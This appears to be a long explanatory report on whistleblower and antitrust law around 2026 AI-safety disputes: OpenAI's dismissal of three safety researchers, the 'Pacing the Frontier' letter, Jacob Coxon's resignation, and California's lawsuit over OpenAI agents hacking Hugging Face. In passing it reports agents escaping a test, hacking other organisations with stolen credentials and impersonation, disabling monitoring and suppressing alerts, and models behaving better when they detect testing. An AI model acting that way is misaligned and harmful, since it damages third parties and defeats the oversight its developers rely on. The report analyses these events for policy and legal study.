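Korbak was free to talk to METR, and by his account OpenAI had assigned him to do so, but that doesn't make METR a recipient of protected disclosures under SB 53 or section 1102.5, the general California law. SB 53 covers disclosures to a colleague with authority to investigate. A lawyer for Korbak could argue that METR stood in for such a colleague because it was investigating on OpenAI's behalf, but the act requires the colleague to be a covered employee, and nobody at METR was.

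OpenAI's own policy also doesn't clearly protect staff who raise issues with METR, which isn't a government agency. In 2024 a spokeswoman said that the policy protects staff who raise issues, "including to any national, federal, state, or local government agency" (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024)).

The complaints inside OpenAI are a better basis for a claim. Balesni took the monitoring problem to a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak complained internally about METR's access. At least some of the people they complained to presumably had authority over them. Published accounts don't mention a report by any of the three to the Attorney General, the SEC or the EU AI Office, so a lawsuit would probably have to be based on what they said internally.

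Balesni could lose even if a court believed him completely and found that OpenAI had dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI can dismiss at-will staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and SB 53 doesn't forbid that one. To win, he would also need to show that his internal complaints contributed to the dismissal, or that the dismissal violated some other public policy.

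California could close this gap by adding evaluators to the list of recipients, but only for information covered by their agreement with the developer. A company could still punish someone who gave an evaluator a secret design that the evaluator had no permission to see.

### Whether their concerns were of a protected kind

All three worked on safety and alignment teams, so they were probably covered employees. It is less certain that they reported a kind of danger the law covers.

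SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, which is harder to catch if nobody can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test. But the danger must also be specific and large enough to meet the act's threshold, and a proposal that every company should avoid a certain type of design falls short of identifying such a danger. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but a court would want to know which model he meant and how it would cause the harm.

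A complaint about Astra itself would be stronger. If one of the researchers had told a manager that Astra's hidden reasoning would defeat the monitoring OpenAI relied on to contain it, and had cited the July attack, the complaint would nearly meet the danger standard. If OpenAI had promised that monitoring in its published framework, the complaint would also allege a breach of SB 53, and section 1102.5 would apply. Nobody has published such a message. Korbak's objection about METR's access is the weakest of the complaints, because no law required OpenAI to give METR access.

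The worry about opaque designs was largely about incentives. A company that gives up a more powerful design alone may lose to one that doesn't, so Balesni wanted developers to agree to give up such designs together. The law gives the least protection to this kind of concern, even when specialists raise it with the people who could act on it.

### How a court would test OpenAI's reason

If at least one complaint qualified, the researcher would have to show that it probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Both Section 1102.5 and SB 53 set this test.

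The three call OpenAI's explanation a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. Employers rarely write down a forbidden motive, so courts usually have to infer it from the circumstances. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks it suspicious that OpenAI gave each of them a different weak reason in simultaneous meetings. Wang's case seems the most awkward for the company. She says OpenAI dismissed her over access to an inbox, but it now says it had no problem with the access, so a court would want to know whether it had another reason.

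Timing is a weaker argument. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, which promises an external auditor. But the leak investigation had begun before the signing.

Several facts also support OpenAI's side. A press report had given it an obvious reason to investigate, and it questioned other people too. The three employees could each have broken rules in a different way, and holding their meetings at the same time would have stopped them from warning one another. Korbak had also criticized OpenAI openly, posting that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI tolerated such remarks and acted only after a leak, which gives it a decent answer to the charge of retaliation.

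OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have to prove that any of the three was the leaker. An employer can dismiss someone over an honest mistake, so the court would ask whether OpenAI actually acted on its suspicion. Greenblatt's denial, even if true, would not decide the case. But a vague suspicion would hardly be clear and convincing proof, and OpenAI couldn't refuse to explain itself to a judge because it prefers to keep employment matters private. The researchers can't produce the disappearing messages to clear themselves, and OpenAI can't quote them either.

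Other records probably do exist, and a few of them would go a long way towards settling the dispute:

- **The rules on outside contacts as they stood in August, and any permission Balesni received.** OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe rules that were still taking shape.
- **The investigators' file.** It should show whether they reached these three by tracing who had seen the leaked details, or whether someone put their names forward first.
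- **The outcome for the other people questioned.** If colleagues with similar contacts but no history of complaining kept their jobs, that suggests retaliation. If equally vocal colleagues kept theirs, it suggests the opposite.
- **Messages between the people who made the decision**, especially any that mention METR or the proposal on monitoring.
- **Wang's requests to the IT department and her message to the executive**, which could confirm or refute most of her account in an afternoon.

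In the invented example, the order of the engineer's actions could matter a good deal. If she begins by sending an evaluator the two test schedules over Signal, she gives her employer a confidentiality case against her and may gain no protection. If she first writes to her manager or the Attorney General and describes the danger specifically enough to qualify, she has a dated, protected report. Her employer could still accuse her later of mishandling documents, but it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her even without the report.

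OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had given the board a memo about weak security, for which he says he received an official warning. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says the document was harmless. By his account, which Mowshowitz relates in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. The company's October 2026 statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns would contradict that. If a court accepted his account and the law protected the memo, such a remark would nearly establish the first step of the proof. The three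 researchers dismissed in October 2026 have not reported anything so direct.

### What followed

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). He had already said on 2 September that the company's answers about the Hugging Face attack were insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

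Twenty House Democrats signed his letter, dated 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, counts 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

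The signatories couldn't compel one, because their party was in the minority. That changes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members say they will investigate. Its entries from late November are mostly about Nvidia, and none announces an inquiry into the dismissals. A committee that took up the matter could ask for the investigators' file but couldn't reinstate anyone.

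As of December 2026, none of the three seems to have sued OpenAI, and no agency has announced an inquiry into their dismissal. They may be negotiating, they may have complained confidentially, or a lawyer may have told them that the law didn't protect disclosures to METR.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four evaluators will receive internal documents, source code and unreleased versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

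The terms are narrower than the employee-like access Sam Altman pledged in September, as Zvi complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The pilots are limited in length, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal messaging system and face limits on whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Balesni said that in his last week he watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. Transluce may come closest to addressing the question of deadlines, because its second assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

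Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. If an employee told Apollo that a launch bonus had shortened the tests, OpenAI could keep that claim out of the public report unless the employee had documents to support it.

OpenAI published its protocols for these evaluators, which partly meets the letter's request for clear rules. It doesn't seem to have published general rules on what its staff may tell outside safety organisations. Anthropic came closer to doing so in October, when it announced a deal to give METR's staff access like an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. Under a rule like that, the three researchers would have known what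 they could share, but they would have been barred from showing METR the designs that worried them most.

### Whether other staff went quiet

Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He may well be right, but he has an interest in the matter, and the colleagues are anonymous. Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI staff had said nothing in public about the dismissals. They could be afraid, they could be showing ordinary discretion about a personnel matter, or they could have heard the company's reasons and accepted them. Several former employees have said the dismissals will deter dissent, but they are predicting what others will do.

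Some people have kept talking. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture when he resigned that same month, and five people familiar with the company's security problems spoke anonymously to Reuters for its November report. But an evaluator needs people who will speak while they still work there. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang, who fears that they "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

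Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. SB 53 requires OpenAI to share internal reports with its directors at least once a quarter, so the company should be able to compare the number of reports before and after 1 October. A fall would be ambiguous, because OpenAI paused much of its riskiest work in late September and staff may have had less to report. A shift from signed to anonymous reports would be stronger evidence, since a pause in training wouldn't cause it. The new evaluators could also record how many employees decline an interview. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in August, but it isn't known how many others it approached, so there is no baseline.

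Staff could have stopped speaking up even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees who know only that three colleagues mishandled something while working with outsiders will probably avoid outsiders. If they knew the specific offense, such as sending a design to a journalist, they could avoid that and otherwise work as before. OpenAI could reduce their fear by publishing the rule it says was clear, without discussing the three researchers.

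## Joint letters and public resignations over competitive pressure

Mikita Balesni wanted all developers to give up designs that hide a model's reasoning, which no complaint against OpenAI could have achieved. During 2026, many AI employees with similar worries sent joint letters to the government or spoke out publicly, and one resignation drew worldwide attention.

### Why each company waits for the others

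Suppose the engineer's employer and its rival each choose between six weeks and six days of testing. The table gives invented scores for the employer in each outcome, and the rival's scores mirror them.

| | Rival takes six weeks | Rival takes six days |
|---|---|---|
| Employer takes six weeks | 3 | 1 |
| Employer takes six days | 4 | 2 |

The employer gains a point by hurrying, whatever the rival does, and the same is true of the rival. Both therefore hurry and score 2, although each would score 3 if both took six weeks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the AI race to one. If the engineer's complaint led a regulator to restore the tests at her company alone, its score would fall from 2 to 1, and the rival would still launch after six days.

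Her employer will probably reply that it would slow down if the others did. With these scores that would be untrue, because hurrying while the rival waits scores 4, compared with 3 when both wait. It would be true if the executives feared what a rushed model might do enough to lower that 4 below 3. Companies that prefer to slow down together mainly need proof that their rivals are doing it, while companies that would rather cheat also need to face penalties.

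### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that models might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

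*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the letter's signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

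Staff at those two companies were therefore hardly defying their employers by signing, but 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, remained anonymous. Some may have worked at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Others may have wanted privacy. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 withheld their names, so speaking openly had since become easier, at least on terms the company accepted.

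The letter doesn't mention any particular company's schedule, bonus or broken promise, so the engineer could sign it without revealing anything confidential, but officials who read it would learn nothing about her six days of tests. The letter does address the rival's release date, which a complaint about her own company can't change. Some signatories went further in their own comments, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

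On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California responded to the summer's events. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outsiders verifying compliance. They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

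### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press.

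Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before leaving Anthropic, he took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work there would make him complicit in the race. If Anthropic used the common vesting schedule, he left before any of his shares vested.

Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His reply supports Coxon's account of his colleagues' fears, but not the charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up that week.

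Some employees preferred to organise. Two days after Coxon's posts, a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments together. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. The engineer knows about one shortened test, but a group with members at several developers could find out whether others had seen the same thing. Members would risk breaching confidentiality if they compared schedules.

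### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises. First, developers would let evaluators work inside their companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before going further. The limits might also cover the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, other governments would join, with international inspections.

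Only the second and third steps deal directly with competition. An evaluator can report that a company shortened its tests because of a rival's launch date, but the rival can still launch.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman had told OpenAI staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that the three companies had been in talks for weeks and were working on an industry standards body. Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax.

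By late November, no joint slowdown had followed. OpenAI and Anthropic had continued building more powerful systems, although they restricted access to some of them.

### The hearing in New York

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. He also described an incentive problem, saying that AI companies run on a startup mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later (quoted in The Indian Express, *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*).

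Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear at the New York City Council hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also sent a representative, but SpaceX's AI unit did not. The council could therefore question OpenAI in public days after the company dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said she had not been involved in that decision but that the company had strong policies against retaliation, Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

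Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can control them. This standard is stricter than those in many published frameworks. An employee could compare it with OpenAI's internal practices, but a remark at a hearing is not a framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

One of several bills before the council would give whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company paid after they reported a violation. Coxon would have received nothing, because he didn't report a violation. Another bill would require outside validation of some systems before companies could deploy them in the city. This might help with the engineer's missing tests, if the validator had to examine biological risks and the New York market mattered enough to the developer to wait for validation. A third proposal, for a "kill switch" to shut down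 rogue systems, would do little about competition. Coxon told the council that such a switch might be useful in the short term but that developers needed to slow down.

### Staff concerns in November

The concerns persisted on 24 November, when Axios published Mills's interviews with people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, some researchers believed people could keep control of much stronger models, while others wanted to pause training immediately. They were mostly worried about models the companies had not released.

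One of their concerns also affects the engineer's complaint. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Six weeks of tests could therefore also give false reassurance, so she would need to explain what the extra weeks were for. This problem weakens her case less than some others, because fine-tuning a model and working with outside biologists can reveal abilities that a quick automated test misses.

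After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said that rapid development and safety did not necessarily conflict. He promised that the company would not speed up training or release until it was confident of keeping its models under control, and that it would not give in to commercial or political pressure. Shareholders can now hold him to a public statement, but the company still judges for itself when it has done enough to be confident.

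### Warnings or incidents

Officials and executives were responding to both the employees' warnings and the agents' attacks. The order of events and the reasons people gave help separate the effects of the two.

| Response | Timing | Reasons given or apparent focus |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators' call for a pacing framework | Five days before Coxon resigned | Agents that cheated in tests and hacked companies |
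| Amodei's essay | Four days after | AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's promise of a bill to pause AI development | The next day | Coxon's warning, though Sanders had already called for regulation |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Public on 30 September, after several weeks' work | How developers contain their agents and disclose incidents |
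| New York City hearing | Four weeks after | Rogue agents, weapons and other risks, with Coxon as an invited witness |

The companies began talking about slowing down before these events. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably also started their talks before Coxon resigned.

He seems to have added publicity and urgency. Employees who had complained in private chats began complaining under their own names, and Sanders repeated his words within a day. There is little reason to credit him with prompting Amodei's essay, since the subject was already under discussion and Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, but the resignation may have affected when Amodei published it.

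The incidents gave regulators more to investigate than a prediction would, because the FTC can demand records of how a company contained its agents. They also prompted some of the warnings. Coxon told The New York Times that events like the Hugging Face attack had increased his concern. Without them, he might have stayed, or his resignation might have drawn much less attention. Nine people also described meetings of employees at several companies after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

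### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. In other cases, they weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. A court might see rivals' promise to improve their models more slowly as a limit on output.

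Good intentions may not be a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected this defence. An AI developer that defended a slowdown by saying competition makes models unsafe would be making much the same argument.

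Holland & Knight suggests that a court would take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule. Such an agreement would also leave launch dates unchanged.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes officials' sceptical responses to an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use the combination to keep rivals out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

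Any new guidance might build on a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the FTC reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Developers could probably warn each other in the same way about a weakness in their models. But the 2014 statement does not cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development, and neither official appears to have approved such an agreement. In December 2024 the government also withdrew its general guidelines for companies working with competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

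In September, without waiting for any guidance, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the executives' public exchange on 12 September formed an illegal agreement that would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules.

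The plaintiffs would have to show that the executives agreed to do something, not just that they shared an opinion. The July letter seems to be weak evidence of an agreement, because its signatories asked the government to act and made no promises to each other. Courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together. Still, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the next letter or at least edit it.

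Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that employee groups at two developers could each refuse to build a model with hidden reasoning if the other group did the same. Negotiations between unions face less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. According to the post, the plan might still be on the border of legality, especially if the chief executives had quietly arranged it. It also would not stop a third company whose staff had not organised from building such a model.

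### What the sceptics say

Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* points out that Coxon released no documents, revealed no wrongdoing and identified no specific harm. This is fair, and it explains why a regulator could do little with his posts. But he was complaining about a race that developers acknowledge in their own policies, and publishing internal papers could have exposed him to a lawsuit. He could have made his account more useful without documents, for instance by describing decisions to set aside a safety concern because of a rival's progress, though as a pretraining researcher he may not have witnessed many.

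The warnings could also serve as advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and an employee who resigned to promote the company would be giving up his job to do it. The suspicion is more reasonable when the warnings come from executives. Anthropic had a record stock market debut despite its warnings, though that doesn't show that they helped.

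AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that leading developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. It notes that in September they called for binding oversight, then signed the White House Accord, whose controls they already had in place. That is awkward for the companies, but they may have signed only because Trump offered nothing stronger. Rules on audits and paperwork could well burden small competitors. A limit on the largest training runs would restrict the leaders first, although it could also protect their lead.

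Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears "made up" and saw no need for a slowdown. Nvidia makes enormous profits from AI chips, so he has at least as strong a financial motive as the people he criticises. These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show who is right. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so at least the fear of losing control of a model has some basis. The prediction that AI could kill everyone by 2030 goes far beyond that incident.

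Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the July letter on the grounds that executives who want to slow down "could just stop". The usual answer is that their rivals would overtake them. However, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. A company can evidently slow down alone for a while, so an executive who says rivals make it impossible to restore five weeks of testing is probably exaggerating.

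The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American developers slowed down. The letter's signatories had anticipated this objection and asked for an international effort, but Chinese state media presented the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain Chinese companies. Catalini's objection will remain the hardest to answer until a Chinese developer or official agrees to some form of verification.

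### What protects a signature or a post

Whistleblower law offers little protection to people who sign a letter like the July one. The letter was addressed to the US government, but it described no specific danger from a particular developer's work and alleged no breach of law, so it probably fails the tests in both SB 53 and section 1102.5. Coxon's posts also described no such danger and alleged no breach, and he addressed them to the public. Even the EU's Directive would require information about a breach.

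Employees who act together may have some protection under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on organising at work. The act covers "concerted activity", which means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions, so a joint letter is safer than a post by one person. The letter's concerns must also have some connection with the workplace. Astral Codex Ten suggests that safety team staffing and whistleblower protection would count, and that researchers' fear of AI automating their own jobs might too. The fear that AI will kill everyone probably wouldn't, because it is not specific to the workplace. This is a blogger's reading, and no court seems to have tested it at an AI company. The act also excludes supervisors, so many of the July letter's senior signatories could not rely on it.

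California also forbids employers from controlling or punishing their employees' political activity. Signing a petition for new government policy looks like political activity, so this law may offer the best argument to an employee fired for signing one. The law would not excuse publishing confidential information along with the signature.

In practice, employees may be safer because they are hard to replace. A developer that dismissed hundreds of researchers for signing a letter would damage itself badly. That doesn't protect an engineer who posts alone about a launch bonus. Astral Codex Ten recommends that people in her position first speak to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice. It also warns that companies easily identify a leaker who has already complained internally, as the engineer has.

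## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The signatories of the July letter blamed competition between developers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead blamed OpenAI's priorities when he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

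Jan Leike made much the same complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024. Bonta has to turn the complaint into a legal claim a judge can decide. California has no law against a company having the wrong priorities, so he relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are older and much more general.

### The alleged facts

The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", the usual wording for claims a plaintiff believes but may not yet be able to prove. No court has ruled on the allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

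According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI instead removed the safeguards used on its public models and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper monitoring. Removing safeguards is normal in some tests, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But it makes the barriers around the test and human monitoring more important.

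The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Ignoring the signs would reveal much more about OpenAI's priorities than missing them, because it would mean the company had decided that something else mattered more, rather than that its monitoring was poor. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state further alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

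Bonta describes other incidents to show that the attack was not an isolated incident. Agents allegedly got into code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health data, and some obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He also cites OpenAI's publications. The company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

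The most widely reported allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar to it. IBTimes UK more carefully describes them as cases the company reported, not as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. Without the list of incidents, outsiders can't tell how many were serious, or whether any happened because a deadline cut preparations short.

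### The subpoena and the answers

California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, after opening a formal investigation of the attack. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident.

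The state gives a very different account of what followed. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. It accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can brief investigators many times and still withhold the documents they most want. The subpoena, OpenAI's formal response and any list of withheld documents would show which account is fairer.

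### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. According to *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post by a LessWrong forum user (Vinyas, 2026), the state alleges all three and adds a separate nuisance claim.

| Claim | What the state must show | Where the company's priorities matter |
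|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that many people share | In showing that OpenAI knew of the danger and had no good reason to accept it |
| Unlawful practice | A business practice broke another law, in this case the law on nuisance | As for nuisance |
| Unfair practice | On one common test, the harm outweighs the usefulness of the practice | In judging OpenAI's reasons for the practice |
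| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | Hardly at all, because the state need not prove intent |

The fraud claim is probably the simplest. The state needs to show that OpenAI's testing differed from its public statement about safe testing, but not why. Vinyas notes that the state also treats the agents' own tricks, such as impersonation and the use of stolen credentials, as deceptive acts by OpenAI. That argument is riskier, since a judge would have to hold the company responsible for a deception that perhaps no employee intended.

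Nuisance is harder to prove. The classic examples are a polluted stream or a blocked road. Under sections 3479 and 3480 of the Civil Code, a public nuisance can include an obstruction of the free use of property if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the agents' break-ins obstructed the use of property and that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected device at risk. OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company concerns only that company, and that a risk to everybody online is too vague to count. The state would then need to show how the attack affected Hugging Face's many users, or how likely another attack is.

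California courts have accepted nuisance claims over products. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Central to that case was that the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. The state would similarly want to prove that OpenAI knew its models could break out of a test, and it could cite the warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks that OpenAI has been publishing for years.

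### Whether culture is part of the claim

None of these claims requires proof of a bad culture. The state could win even if any careless testing of OpenAI's agents resulted from disorganised management rather than a desire to grow or beat rivals. It could also lose despite proving that OpenAI cared only about growth, if the company's statements were accurate and its tests reasonably safe.

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a list of alleged violations that includes deficient procedures, testing a dangerous product without oversight, misleading statements and "disregard for public safety". The last of these is the closest the state comes to calling an attitude unlawful, but a judge would still look for conduct that showed the disregard.

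Evidence of the company's culture can still help the state. It helps to rebut the claim that the attack was a freak event caused by unpredictable machines. It also affects how a judge weighs the tests' usefulness, because leaving a test unmonitored to save a week looks worse than doing so because no monitoring tool existed. Finally, it matters for the size of any penalty, because section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code directs the court to consider, among other things, whether misconduct was wilful and how long it persisted. Evidence that managers repeatedly put a launch date first is directly relevant to both.

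Other plaintiffs have used motive in a similar way. In its June 2026 suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office attributed ChatGPT's harms to an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and also asked the court to end a public nuisance. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit about the chatbot's effect on a man in a mental health crisis, says more about deadlines. It alleges that Sam Altman, facing competition, overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week. OpenAI has said that it didn't cut corners on GPT-4o. The lawyers quote an unnamed employee and Leike's remark about "shiny products". Insiders' public statements about priorities have therefore already been used in a lawsuit.

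If the engineer in the invented example took her papers to the Attorney General, he or she could use them in the same way in a claim like California's. The two schedules could show that a statement about thorough testing was misleading. The bonus letter and the manager's reply would then suggest that the company had cut the tests deliberately, which could raise the penalty. On their own, the letter and reply would prove neither fraud nor a nuisance.

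### The missing claim under SB 53

California doesn't seem to have sued under SB 53, although the law had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision of the Civil Code, and Vinyas lists no claim under SB 53.

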